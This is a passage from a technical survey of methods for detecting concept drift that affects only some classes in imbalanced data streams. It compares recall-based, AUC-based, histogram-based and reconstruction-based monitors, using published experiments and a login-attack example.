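The second step is flawed because its formula for s_i is correct for a plain average of i items, which becomes steadily more precise, but not for a time-decayed recall, which always depends mainly on the last few items. If true recall is 90%, the standard deviation of the time-decayed recall stays near 0.07, but after 100 items s_i has shrunk to 0.03. A single mistake then lowers R from 0.90 to 0.81 and p_i − s_i to 0.77. This is below the drift threshold of 0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81, so one mistake is enough to discard the model. Wang and Abraham identified this mismatch as the reason for DDM-OCI's frequent false alarms.

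Wang and colleagues tested the method on streams of 1,000 items from two classes in a ratio of 1:9, with any change coming at item 501. They used three sources of data:

- SEA is an artificial problem in which an item's class depends on whether the sum of two numbers exceeds a threshold. The drift moves the threshold.
- STAGGER is an artificial problem about the size, shape and colour of objects. At first only small red objects belong to the minority class, and the drift changes this rule.
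- iNemo is a motion sensor with simulated faults. A fault first adds 500 to a gyroscope signal. After the drift it subtracts 500, or in a milder version may do either.

The iNemo streams are the closest to few-class drift, because the faulty signals change while the normal signals do not.

Each source had seven scenarios. Nothing changed in one, only the class shares changed in two, only the concept drifted in two, and both changed together in two. The classifiers were ensembles of 50 models that kept learning from every item. With decision trees or naive Bayes models, minority-class recall dropped sharply after item 500 in all four scenarios with concept drift, but showed no consistent drop in the others. Majority-class recall stayed close to 100% in most cases. Overall accuracy was misleading because, on SEA, it fell further when only the class shares changed than when only the concept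 drifted.

The next table gives the average number of alarms per stream when the classifier used decision trees. Each stream contained one real drift, so the ideal number is 1.

| Change at item 501 | SEA, DDM | SEA, DDM-OCI | STAGGER, DDM | STAGGER, DDM-OCI | iNemo, DDM | iNemo, DDM-OCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large drift | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Small drift | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
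| Large drift and large change in shares | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small drift and small change in shares | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Across the 12 kinds of stream, DDM-OCI raised 27 alarms for 12 real drifts. DDM raised 12 alarms but missed the small drift in two of the three sources. DDM-OCI usually responded sooner, and as a result its recall after the drift was usually better.

False alarms could also delay the detection of a real drift. In the SEA streams with a large drift and a large change in shares, DDM-OCI usually raised a false alarm at around item 434. The reset left it with a new model and lower recorded recall values, and it detected the real drift only at around item 541, about 30 items later than DDM.

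Even a correct alarm did not always help. On iNemo, DDM-OCI detected the drift promptly, but when the class shares stayed fixed, resetting the model made recall recover more slowly than with no detector. The authors suggest that the old model could adapt to the new faults more easily than a new model could learn them from scratch. When faults also became more common, the new model had more examples to learn from, and resetting helped. The detector and the response to its alarms therefore need to be evaluated separately.

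### Monitoring four rates

Recall for one class leaves out the errors made on the other. Wang and Abraham's Linear Four Rates (LFR) detector monitors the recall and precision of both classes in a two-class problem. Precision is the fraction of items the classifier assigns to a class that really belong to it.

They illustrate the need for this with 100 manufactured products, of which 20 are defective. At first the classifier finds 15 of the defects and raises 15 false alarms. Later it finds only 5 and raises 5 false alarms. It makes 20 errors both times, so DDM detects no change, but recall for defects has fallen from 75% to 25%.

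LFR updates a time-decayed average for each rate, as DDM-OCI does for recall. Each new item affects two of the four rates, the recall of its true class and the precision of its predicted class. LFR sets its thresholds differently from DDM-OCI, by estimating each rate from all items since the last reset, simulating many random sequences of right and wrong answers at that rate, and finding the range in which the time-decayed average normally stays. The operator can prepare a table of these ranges in advance, so each new item takes very little computation. As in DDM-OCI, a warning threshold determines which items the new model will learn from.

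Wang and Abraham tested LFR on six kinds of simulated change, with 100 streams of 10,000 items for each. An alarm counted as correct if it came within 200 items of the change. LFR detected 360 of the 600 changes in time, DDM-OCI 112 and DDM 40. Before the changes, LFR raised 74 false alarms, DDM 174 and DDM-OCI 1,490. When recall for a minority class fell from 75% to 25% with no change in overall error, LFR detected 91 of the 100 changes in time, DDM-OCI 43 and DDM none.

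These results probably overstate LFR's advantage. The LFR paper says that the detectors' settings were selected to show LFR's "dominating performance". It also raised DDM-OCI's thresholds from the original 2 and 3 standard errors to 10 and 20. On one of the four public data sets, a stream of newsgroup messages with mild changes in the reader's interests, LFR made 3 timely detections and DDM-OCI made 21. Still, LFR's simulated thresholds fix an error in DDM-OCI, and LFR's advantage on the simulated streams was large.

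Does an LFR alarm show which class changed? The login detector's four rates suggest that only the recalls are a safe guide:

| | Attack recall | Normal recall | Attack precision | Normal precision | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 90% | 97.5% | 90% | 97.5% | 4% |
| Fast attacks get faster | 90% | 97.5% | 90% | 97.5% | 4% |
| Medium attacks get faster | 90% | 97.5% | 90% | 97.5% | 4% |
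| A quarter of attacks slow down | 65% | 97.5% | 87% | 92% | 9% |
| Attacks rise to 40% of traffic | 90% | 97.5% | 96% | 94% | 5.5% |

When a quarter of the attacks slow down, three of the four rates fall, including the precision of the normal class, although normal traffic has not changed. Only the recalls identify the class that changed, because the recall of a class depends only on that class's inputs if the classifier is fixed. Precision depends on the inputs of both classes and on their proportions, so LFR can raise an alarm when attacks become more common, even if the attacks themselves have not changed. It can also raise one when results improve, and Wang and Abraham note that some operators may want to turn those alarms off.

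To reduce false alarms, Yu, Abraham and colleagues (2017), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing*, added a second stage to LFR. When LFR raises an alarm, this stage takes equal-sized blocks of items from before and after the suspected change, trains a classifier on the first block and measures its error on the second. It then repeats the training and measurement 1,000 times, each time shuffling the two blocks together and splitting them at random. If nothing has changed, the original split should give an error similar to those from the random splits, so the method confirms the alarm only if the original error is larger than nearly all of the others.

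If the two stages are independent and the second uses a 5% significance level, only one in 20 false alarms from LFR would pass the second stage. But the second stage can't recover a change that LFR missed, and it may reject some correct alarms. If LFR detects 90% of changes and the second stage confirms 90% of those, the combined method detects 81%. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, the second stage made alarms more reliable and usually rejected few correct ones.

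The second stage is also a problem for few-class drift because it measures overall error. A serious fall in a rare class's recall may barely affect overall error, so the second stage may reject a correct alarm. It also doesn't show which class changed. In the four test streams, the second stage clearly lowered the detection rate only on the one with unequal classes, but that stream was also the only one with gradual drift, so the cause is uncertain.

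### Comparing whole tables of results

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how many items of each true class received each predicted label. PerfSim, which Antwi, Viktor and Japkowicz introduced in 2012, compares the matrices from two batches of data. As Wang and Abraham describe it, PerfSim treats each matrix as a list of counts and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. It signals drift if the similarity is below a user-chosen threshold.

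PerfSim uses all the counts, but the largest ones dominate the result. In the example of defective products, the similarity is still 0.97 after recall falls from 75% to 25%. If the matrix separates the class with a 2% share from all the others, the similarity is 0.9999 after that class's recall falls from 90% to 50%. A threshold strict enough to detect this would raise constant false alarms in batches of ordinary size. PerfSim's single score does not identify which class changed, although an operator could look through the two matrices after an alarm. PerfSim also needs a full batch before it can make a comparison.

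### Combining many classes in one score

Most of these detectors were designed for two classes. *AUC estimation and concept drift detection for imbalanced data streams* (Wang and Minku, 2020) extended result monitoring to streams with more classes, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For two classes, AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random member of the first class a higher score for that class than it gives a random member of the second. Because AUC measures how well the scores rank items, it does not depend on the threshold used to assign labels.

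Wang and Minku tried three ways of averaging AUC over a sliding window of recent items:

- PMAUC averages it over every pair of classes.
- WAUC compares each class with all the others together and weights the results by class share.
- EWAUC makes the same comparisons but gives every class equal weight.

They also monitored the G-mean, the geometric mean of the recalls of all classes. To decide when to raise an alarm, they used a Page–Hinkley test, which adds up how far a measure has fallen below its past average.

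When only a few classes drift, the way a metric weights classes affects how much it falls. In one artificial stream with four classes, the two smallest classes swapped distributions while the others stayed the same. WAUC fell less than PMAUC and EWAUC because the two classes that changed had little weight in it.

Equal weights help, but averaging still dilutes a change in a single class. With C classes, each class's comparison with the rest makes up 1/C of EWAUC, and the pairs that include a given class make up 2/C of PMAUC. With 24 classes, these fractions are about 4% and 8%. In Wang and Minku's tests, most streams with four classes had detection rates above 40%, but drift in streams with 16 or 24 classes usually went undetected.

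Detection was slow even when all four classes changed at once. With a window of 500 items, EWAUC detected 61% of the changes after an average of 1,201 items, and the G-mean detected 67% after 1,121. With a window of 50, the G-mean detected every change after an average of 618 items, but its false alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 62%.

None of these measures shows which class has changed, because each combines all the classes into one number. However, calculating EWAUC involves computing an AUC for each class. Monitoring those AUCs separately would identify the class and avoid diluting its change with results from the others, but it would require running many tests at once.

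### How different kinds of drift affect these monitors

Wang and colleagues tested DDM-OCI, LFR and the two-class AUC monitor on three kinds of change in their systematic study of drift in streams with unequal classes. Each stream had 3,000 items. The change began at item 1,501 and was either sudden or spread over 500 items. The data came from SEA and SINE1, another artificial problem, in which a sine curve separates the classes. The classifiers were ensembles of small neural networks that kept learning from every item. Half of them used oversampling, which trains on items from the rarer class more often so that the classifier does not perform poorly on it.

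In the first kind of change, only the proportion of each class changed. In the second, the majority class's inputs shifted while the minority class and the correct boundary stayed the same, so this was few-class drift. In the third, the rule that assigns labels changed. The ranges in the table cover four streams for each kind of change.

| What changed | Detector | Detected, no oversampling | Detected, with oversampling | False alarms per stream, with oversampling |
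|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class shares | DDM-OCI | 45–100% | 94–100% | 2.2–16.6 |
| Class shares | LFR | 100% | 100% | 6.3–26.2 |
| Class shares | AUC | 0% | 0% | 1.0–1.3 |
| Inputs of the majority class | DDM-OCI | 0–90% | 100% | 1.3–4.0 |
| Inputs of the majority class | LFR | 0–100% | 100% | 4.0–13.5 |
| Inputs of the majority class | AUC | 0–4% | 0% | 0.5–1.0 |
| Rule that assigns labels | DDM-OCI | 0–100% | 69–100% | 1.0–3.9 |
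| Rule that assigns labels | LFR | 0–10% | 85–100% | 3.9–13.7 |
| Rule that assigns labels | AUC | 0–100% | 0–2% | 1.0–1.3 |

The detection rates of 100% are less impressive than they look because the study counted the first alarm after a change as correct, however late it came. When the majority class drifted suddenly in the SEA stream, LFR with oversampling raised an alarm about every 200 items. At that rate, an alarm in the second half of the stream was almost certain even if LFR had not responded to the drift. Its average delay of 59 items is better evidence that it did respond. In the gradual version of the stream, the average delay was 196 items, which is about what we would expect by chance.

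Oversampling made a large difference to DDM-OCI and LFR. Without it, the classifier's recall for the minority class in the SINE1 streams was close to zero when that class stayed rare, so recall had almost no room to fall. The AUC monitor, by contrast, detected every change of rule in the SINE1 streams without oversampling and almost none with it. The paper's suggested explanation is that oversampling partly made up for the damage the drift did to the classifier.

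The tests with drift in the majority class also show that a result monitor can raise an alarm for the wrong class. DDM-OCI monitors the minority class, and with oversampling it raised an alarm in all of these streams, although the minority class had not changed. This is probably because the classifier kept learning, and as it adapted to the new majority-class items, it could start to mislabel minority-class items that it used to get right. A fall in a class's recall means that the class itself has changed if the classifier is fixed, but a classifier that keeps learning can lose recall on a class that has not changed.

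Acting on the alarms usually made performance worse, because each alarm led to the model being discarded. After the majority class drifted suddenly in SINE1, the classifier with oversampling and no detector had an average G-mean of 0.82, compared with 0.20 with resets from LFR and 0.15 with resets from DDM-OCI. According to the study, resetting is a poor response to changes in class shares or in the inputs of a class, because the old boundary is still correct and the old model is still useful.

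### Changes that leave recall alone

A class can change completely without its recall changing. When the fast or medium attacks get faster, all four of the login detector's rates stay the same. Recall can also stay steady because two changes cancel out, for example if one group of attackers becomes easier to catch while an equally large group learns to avoid detection. The operator would then not know about the new method of attack.

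Ross and colleagues argued that drift rarely leaves the error rate unchanged and that, when it does, detecting it is "not paramount" because the classifier works as well as before. That is reasonable if the operator only wants to know whether performance has fallen. But retraining can help even when the error rate hasn't changed, as in the example from Stucchi and colleagues, where it would halve the errors. The operator may also want to know that attackers have changed their methods before the change causes errors.

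Monitoring the classifier's confidence in the true label can give an earlier warning. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines a prediction-uncertainty index, u = 1 − f_y(x), where f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the item's true class y. Suppose the detector used to give one kind of attack a 95% probability of being an attack, and now gives it only 55%. It still labels these items correctly, so recall is unchanged, but u has risen from 0.05 to 0.45. Calculating u requires the true label, so this is still a result monitor.

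Their detector makes one histogram of u for an earlier window of data and another for a later window. It puts all misclassified items in one bin and divides the correctly classified ones among several others. It compares the two histograms with a chi-squared test and repeats this for every possible dividing point between the windows.

Lu and colleagues prove that identical histograms imply equal error rates, but that the converse does not hold. They conclude that the index is at least as sensitive as the error rate. The index does contain at least as much information, but a test based on it may be less sensitive when data is limited. If the only change is a small rise in errors, a test spread over many bins can need more data to detect it than a test of the error rate alone.

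The index counts items from all classes in the same histogram, so a class with a 2% share can move at most 2% of the counts, even if the classifier's confidence changes for all its members. An operator could make a separate histogram for each true class, but the published method does not do this.

The other main weakness is with classes that the classifier already handles badly. If recall is 10%, it can fall by at most 10 percentage points. Even a drop to zero takes 63 consecutive misses to detect, if the threshold is a run as unlikely under the old recall as a deviation of three standard errors. For a class that makes up 2% of the stream, that requires about 3,150 items from the stream, compared with 450 when recall falls from 90% to 50%. If recall is already zero, drift cannot lower it.

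In the 2013 tests by Wang and colleagues, ensembles of neural networks had such low recall for the minority class on SEA and iNemo that the drift caused no visible drop. Wang and Minku found the same on real data from chemical sensors, which identify six gases and drift over the months. The G-mean was zero most of the time because the classifier missed at least one gas completely, and the G-mean monitor never raised an alarm. The AUC monitors raised about one alarm per run, and retraining improved PMAUC in the last month from 0.59 to about 0.67, but the G-mean stayed at zero because the classifier still missed at least one gas.

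The uncertainty index would not help much with such a class. Its histogram puts all misclassified items in the same bin, so nothing in it changes if the classifier got every item in the class wrong before the drift and still does afterwards. In their systematic study, Wang and colleagues note that all the detectors they tested rely on classification performance, which may explain why the detectors' success depended so much on the classifier. They recommend developing other types of detector.

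## Monitoring the input distribution of each class

A class-conditional monitor compares each class's recent inputs with its earlier ones and does not rely on classification performance. For the login detector, it compares recent attacks with earlier attacks, and recent normal traffic with earlier normal traffic.

Because the monitor does not use a classifier, it works as well for a class with 10% recall as for one with 90%. Its results also stay the same if the operators retrain or replace the classifier.

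Monitoring the input distribution of each class can detect a change before it causes any errors. For example, when the medium-speed attacks get faster, the login detector makes no more errors than before, but Pearson's statistic for the attack class is about 83, well above the threshold of 7.8. The operator learns that attackers are changing their methods while the detector still catches them.

The monitor can also detect changes that leave no trace in the overall inputs, as when two clusters exchange labels.

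Stucchi and colleagues give two reasons to care about drift that causes few errors. In industrial monitoring, engineers want to diagnose any change in the data promptly. In open-set recognition, a classifier must also reject items that belong to no known class, so its boundary around a known class may need updating even if accuracy on the known classes has not fallen.

Monitoring each class's inputs will raise many alarms that need no response. When the fast attacks get faster, the statistic for the attack class is about 107, although neither the errors nor the best boundary has changed. The class's recall can help the operator decide whether the change matters yet.

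### Building a histogram for each class

With many features, a histogram on a regular grid needs far too many bins. *QuantTree* (Boracchi, Carrera and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by fixing the number of bins in advance and using the reference data to set their boundaries. To make K equally full bins from N reference items, the method picks a feature at random and cuts off the N/K items with either the lowest or the highest values, also chosen at random. These items form the first bin, and the method repeats the process on the remaining items until it has K bins.

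In the earlier example, fast daytime attackers and slow night-time attackers exchange working hours. The table shows one histogram that QuantTree could build from 256 attacks.

| Bin | Contents | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 64 slowest attacks | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | Of the rest, the 64 latest at night | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | Of the rest, the 64 fastest | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | The remaining 64 | 25% | 25% |

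Separate tests of speed and hours would miss this change. The histogram reveals it because each cut applies only to the items that earlier cuts left over, so a bin can depend on several features at once. (If every cut happened to use speed, the histogram would miss the change too.)

QuantTree also makes it easier to set a threshold. Suppose the method cuts off the L lowest of N reference values. The true probability that a future item falls below the cut varies with which items happened to be in the reference set. Boracchi and colleagues prove that this probability follows a beta distribution with parameters L and N − L + 1, whatever the distribution of the data. This holds because the cut depends only on the order of the values, and the same argument applies to each later cut.

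When nothing has changed, the distribution of any statistic calculated from the bin counts therefore depends only on the number of reference items, the bins' target proportions and the number of new items. The designers can find thresholds by simulating uniform random numbers and use those thresholds on any data. Boracchi and colleagues ran 2.5 million simulations for each setting. With 32 bins, 4,096 reference items and batches of 64, their threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate is 64, compared with 61 from the standard chi-squared distribution.

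The proof assumes continuous features. Network data often include features with only a few possible values, such as the protocol or the number of failed logins. If 150 of the 256 reference attacks have the same value, no cut on that feature can separate exactly 64 of the 256, and the simulated thresholds are no longer exact.

### Class Distribution Monitoring

QuantTree was designed to test one batch at a time. Frittoli, Carrera and Boracchi (2022), in *Nonparametric and Online Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams using QuantTree*, adapted it to test after every item. Their method, QT-EWMA, keeps an exponentially weighted moving average of the proportion of items in each bin. Class Distribution Monitoring (CDM), the method of Stucchi and colleagues, runs a separate copy of QT-EWMA for each class:

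1. Before monitoring starts, the operators split the labelled reference data by class and build a QuantTree histogram for each one. Every bin k has a target proportion q_k, and its moving average Z_k starts at that value.
2. When an item arrives with a label, CDM finds the bin that contains it in the histogram for that class.
3. It updates the moving average of every bin in that histogram: Z_k = (1 − λ) Z_k + λ b_k, where b_k is 1 for the bin that contains the item and 0 for the others.
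4. It measures how far the averages are from their targets: T = Σ (Z_k − q_k)² / q_k.
5. If T is above the threshold for that class, CDM raises an alarm and reports the class.

CDM skips unlabelled items. A labelled item affects only the moving averages of its own class, and the bin boundaries never change.

As an example of one update, suppose λ = 0.03 and the attack class's averages for the four bins above are 0.26, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.24. A fast attack then arrives at night, which puts it in bin 2.

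| Bin | Target q | Z before | b | Z after | Contribution to T before | Contribution to T after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.2522 | 0.0004 | 0.0000 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.3016 | 0.0036 | 0.0107 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.2134 | 0.0036 | 0.0054 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.2328 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.017 |

One attack doubles T, but T is still small. If the threshold were 0.15, the average value of T would pass it about 21 attacks after the two groups exchanged hours. For an attack type that makes up 2% of traffic, 21 attacks occur in about 1,050 connections.

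Stucchi and colleagues used a λ of 0.03 and 16 bins per class. At this λ, an item's weight in the averages halves after about 23 more items of its class, and each average is about as noisy as a plain average of 66 items. With a larger λ, the averages would respond faster to large changes, but noise would hide small ones.

The threshold has to vary with the number of items that have arrived from the class. T is zero at the start, and with four equal bins it is 0.0027 after the first item, whichever bin that item falls in. A constant threshold would therefore make false alarms very unlikely at first and more likely later. QT-EWMA instead varies its threshold so that the chance of a false alarm at each item, given no earlier alarm, is always 1/ARL0. Stucchi and colleagues prove that with these thresholds CDM has the same ARL0 as the monitor for a single class.

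The thresholds depend on the size of the reference set, so all the classes can share one sequence of thresholds if they have the same number of reference items. Stucchi and colleagues used 256 per class in their tests. In practice, an operator might have 5,000 normal connections and 60 attacks, and would then need a separate sequence for each class.

CDM needs little computing power. With M classes and K bins each, it stores M × K moving averages and updates K of them for each labelled item. Any test that keeps the chance of a false alarm constant over time can replace QT-EWMA. *Change Detection in Multivariate data streams* (Nogara Notarianni, Leveni and colleagues, 2024) describes one candidate, KQT-EWMA, which is built from a kernel-based version of QuantTree.

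A weakness of CDM is that its histograms may ignore some features. Sixteen bins require only 15 cuts, and each cut uses one randomly chosen feature. The insect recordings on which Stucchi and colleagues tested CDM have 33 features, so a histogram would use about 12 of them on average. A change in any other feature would show up only if it also affected how items were distributed among the bins. Using more bins would cover more features, but each bin would contain fewer reference items.

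Frittoli and colleagues warn that histograms may be unsuitable for images and signals, and that changes become harder to detect as the number of dimensions grows. The usual solution is to extract a smaller set of features first, but the monitor can then detect only changes that affect those features.

### Reconstruction error for each class

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector, RBM-IM, is based on a restricted Boltzmann machine instead of histograms. This neural network learns to reproduce its inputs, so if it has learned what attacks look like, it should reproduce a familiar attack well and an unfamiliar one badly.

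The network has a visible layer v for the features, a hidden layer h and an added class layer z. Units in the hidden layer connect to units in the other two layers, but units in the same layer do not connect to each other. The network assigns an energy to every combination of values:

E(v,h,z) = − Σ a_i v_i − Σ b_j h_j − Σ c_k z_k − Σ v_i h_j w_ij − Σ h_j z_k u_jk

The weights w and u describe the connections, and a, b and c are biases that make individual units more or less likely to be active. The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E), so training lowers the energy of combinations that resemble the data. In practice, the network reconstructs each small batch of items, and training adjusts the weights to bring the reconstructions closer to the originals.

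RBM-IM uses a class-balanced loss, which gives more weight to items from rare classes, because the network would otherwise mostly learn about the largest classes. In the standard form of this loss, an item from a class with n training items has a weight of (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ). With β = 0.999, an attack from a class of 20 counts about 32 times as much as a connection from a class of 1,000. It would have to count 50 times as much for the two classes to have equal total weight. The ratio is lower because the formula is based on the assumption that each additional item from a large class adds less new information.

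Once the network is trained, RBM-IM looks for drift as follows:

1. It enters an item's features and true label, and calculates the hidden layer from them.
2. It reconstructs the features and the label from the hidden layer.
3. It calculates the reconstruction error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the originals and the reconstructions.
4. It averages this error for each class over a mini-batch of 25 to 100 items.
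5. It fits a straight line to each class's recent averages. The slope of the line is the trend.
6. It applies a Granger causality test to the trends from successive mini-batches and signals drift in a class if the test finds no relationship between them.

Suppose an attack has feature values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the network reconstructs them as 0.7 and 0.4. It gives the label "attack" a probability of 0.9 and "normal" 0.1. All four differences are 0.1, so the error is 0.2. Later, an attack arrives with values of 0.2 and 0.3. The network reconstructs them as 0.6 and 0.4 and gives "attack" a probability of only 0.6. The error is now 0.7.

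The network continues to train during monitoring, so it can adapt when a rare class becomes common. But it may adapt to a slow drift before the error has risen enough to be detected. All the classes share the same hidden layer, so training on a class that has changed can alter the reconstructions of classes that have not, which could raise an alarm for the wrong class. CDM avoids this problem because each class has its own histogram.

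### Is a failed Granger test evidence of drift?

A Granger test checks whether one series helps forecast another. RBM-IM treats a relationship between successive trends as a sign that the class is stable, and no relationship as a sign of drift. This reasoning has several problems.

When a class is stable, its reconstruction error fluctuates randomly around a constant level. The resulting small slopes may not help predict each other, in which case RBM-IM would signal drift even though nothing has changed.

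The trend can also be predictable during a drift. If attackers slow down a little every day and the network does not keep up, the error rises steadily. Each slope then predicts the next one well, which RBM-IM would treat as a sign of stability. Korycki and Krawczyk apply the test to first differences (the changes from one value to the next), but this does not solve the problem because the slope is about zero in a stable class and constant in a class whose error rises steadily, so its first differences are random noise in both cases.

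Successive trends are somewhat related because their windows share most of their data. This overlap may prevent many false alarms in a stable stream, but it is also present during a drift. RBM-IM uses ADWIN, which shortens the window when the average changes. A shorter window would reduce the overlap and could make the Granger test fail to find a relationship, but the detection would then come mainly from ADWIN.

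Rare classes are also a problem because a test can fail to find a relationship when it has too little data, and RBM-IM would count that as drift. The paper describes the detector as free of user-defined thresholds, but any such test needs a significance level, which the paper does not give.

A failed Granger test is therefore weak evidence of drift. The reconstruction error is a reasonable quantity to monitor, but a more direct test would check whether a class's reconstruction error has risen above its past level, as ECDD does for the error rate. The paper's experiments do not show how well the Granger test detects drift, because they measured the performance of a classifier with RBM-IM attached and did not test this step separately.

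### Monitoring fewer dimensions

A third method, HRDS, reduces the number of features before it looks for drift. In *Hierarchical reduced-space drift detection framework for multivariate supervised data streams*, Zhang, Tino and Yao (2023) first train a support vector machine on the reference data to find the direction in feature space that best separates the two classes. Each item's position along that direction becomes its new feature. If one direction is not enough, the method removes it from the data and trains again to find another at right angles to it, but the experiments used only one direction.

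HRDS then runs one detector on all the data and a separate one for each class, so every labelled item goes to two detectors. The overall detector receives more items than any class detector, which helps when all the classes change in the same way. The class detectors are more sensitive when only one class changes.

The detectors use confidence intervals to detect changes in the mean and variance. When one raises an alarm, HRDS estimates when the change began and uses Hotelling's T² test to compare the data since then with that detector's reference data. It confirms the alarm only if the test finds a difference. Hotelling's test compares means, so HRDS could reject a correct alarm about a class that has become more spread out around the same mean, unless the test receives the variance as a separate feature.

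After a confirmed alarm, HRDS keeps as much of the old reference data as it can. If the attacks have changed and normal traffic has not, the attack detector starts again with recent attacks only, while the normal detector adds recent normal traffic to its existing data. If an alarm is not confirmed, the detector that raised it usually stays as it is. Operators therefore do not have to collect new reference data for every class when only one changes, which is particularly useful when labels are expensive.

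Reducing the data to one dimension makes monitoring faster and leaves fewer features that could cause false alarms. However, a single direction can also make HRDS miss drift, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as detecting drift regardless of its effect on classification. In the earlier example of two round clouds side by side, the best direction for separating them is horizontal, so HRDS would miss an upward move of the second cloud even though retraining could halve the errors. Adding a second direction would reveal the change, but the example has only two features, so the data would no longer be reduced.

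HRDS also assumes that class shares stay constant. If attacks become more common, the overall detector could raise an alarm that Hotelling's test would confirm. When only the overall detector has a confirmed alarm, HRDS replaces the reference data for both classes, so it would discard data that were still valid.

Zhang and colleagues tested HRDS only with two classes and sudden drift. They expect it to work with more classes or gradual drift if users change the detectors and the dimensionality reduction method.

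### Separating a change in shares from a change in the classes

A change in how common a class is and a change in the inputs within it can call for different responses, so testing for them separately is useful. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) make this argument for medical AI in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Flu becomes more common in winter, which changes the proportion of patients who have it but not necessarily their symptoms. A new variant of a disease may change the symptoms.

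They recommend testing first for a change in class shares. If there is none, they recommend testing the joint distribution of inputs and labels for concept drift, by which they mean a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. If both kinds of change may have happened together, they suggest testing p(x|y) separately for each class, because concept drift changes p(x|y) for at least one class and a change in shares alone doesn't change it for any.

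The table applies Pearson's statistic to the login example, with 1,000 connections in each case and a 5% false-alarm rate for each test.

| Change | All traffic | Class shares | Normal inputs | Attack inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks rise from 20% to 40% of traffic | 199 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter of attacks slow down | 39 | 0 | 0 | 141 |
| Both | 181 | 250 | 0 | 281 |
| Threshold | 9.5 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

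The test on all traffic raises an alarm in every case but does not identify the cause. Its value is slightly lower when both changes happen than when only the shares change. The other three tests identify each change correctly.

If only the shares have changed, the operators can correct the classifier without retraining it. They multiply the probability it gives to each class by the ratio of that class's new share to its old one, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. In the login example, a slow connection has a 20% probability of being an attack. If attacks rise from 20% to 60% of traffic, the ratio is 3 for attacks and 0.5 for normal traffic. The corrected probability of an attack is 60%, so the best label for a slow connection is now "attack".

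Dolin and colleagues also mention Black Box Shift Estimation, which estimates the new class shares from the classifier's confusion matrix and its predictions on unlabelled data. This method assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class has not changed, which class-conditional tests can check.

If p(x|y) has changed, changes in the class shares do not fully explain the drift. But p(y|x) may still be the same, as when attacks that were already fast get faster, so operators deciding whether to retrain still need to check whether the decision boundary has moved.

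Class-conditional monitors cannot detect a change in class shares, so shares need a separate test. If attacks double from 20% to 40% of traffic, CDM's attack monitor receives items twice as often, but the items fall into its bins in the same proportions. The test for shares needs only the labels, so it is much simpler than a test of the inputs.

### Classes with too little reference data

A class-conditional monitor needs enough examples of each class to estimate that class's normal input distribution. Collecting 256 reference examples takes about 12,800 labelled connections for a class that makes up 2% of traffic, and about 256,000 for one that makes up 0.1%. A new class has no reference data, but its label is enough to show that something has changed.

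With few reference items, the bins' true proportions may be far from their targets. When QuantTree makes 16 bins from 256 items, each bin's target is 6.25%, and its true proportion is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points. With 32 items, it is typically off by about 4 points.

These errors keep T above zero even when the class has not changed. They add about 0.06 to its average value with 256 reference items and about 0.45 with 32, compared with about 0.23 from the ordinary randomness of new items. QT-EWMA uses higher thresholds to allow for this, so a small reference set does not cause more false alarms, but real changes take longer to detect. Using fewer bins makes each proportion more accurate but can hide changes that happen within a bin.

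RBM-IM has a similar problem. It did slightly worse than older detectors on four relatively small data sets, and Korycki and Krawczyk think it probably had too little data to learn from.

Frittoli and colleagues developed a version of their method for small reference sets, called QT-EWMA-update. It uses new items to improve its estimates of the bin proportions until it detects a change. This is especially useful after an alarm, when a class's old reference data are out of date and only a few new examples are available. However, a slow drift early on could become part of the reference data before the monitor detects it.

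Operators could also combine several rare attack types into one class to get enough data, but the other types would then dilute a change in any one of them.

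## How the approaches compare in experiments

Researchers disagree about which approach detects few-class drift first and whether a change that doesn't affect the error rate should trigger an alarm. The second disagreement affects the first, because a result monitor will look slow in any test that counts such changes as drift.

### Changing the temperature for some insects

In the most direct comparison, Stucchi and colleagues tested CDM against ECDD, which monitors the overall error rate, and against Scan-B and QT-EWMA, which monitor the inputs. In this test, QT-EWMA used a single histogram for all the data and ignored the labels.

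The data came from INSECTS, a public set of sensor recordings of insects' wing beats at six temperatures. Insects fly differently when the temperature changes, so switching to recordings from another temperature creates a realistic drift. The researchers could also switch the temperature for only some species.

The experiment used four species. In each test, the data for one of the 15 possible combinations of species switched from one of the six temperatures to another, which gives 450 different changes. Each change was tested on 1,000 streams and occurred after 160 items. The thresholds were set so that every detector had an ARL0 of about 375 items. ECDD monitored a nearest-neighbour classifier that did not learn during the stream.

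The table gives the average detection delay in items. The percentages show how much shorter CDM's delay was than the other detector's.

| Species that changed | CDM | ECDD | Scan-B | QT-EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species 1 | 195 | 208 (6%) | 213 (8%) | 268 (27%) |
| Species 2 | 125 | 246 (49%) | 163 (23%) | 195 (36%) |
| Species 3 | 204 | 264 (23%) | 225 (9%) | 279 (27%) |
| Species 4 | 197 | 225 (13%) | 236 (17%) | 266 (26%) |
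| One species, average | 180 | 236 (24%) | 209 (14%) | 252 (28%) |
| Two species, average | 132 | 181 (27%) | 147 (10%) | 194 (32%) |
| Three species, average | 108 | 141 (23%) | 113 (4%) | 154 (30%) |
| All four species | 91 | 122 (25%) | 89 (−3%) | 128 (29%) |

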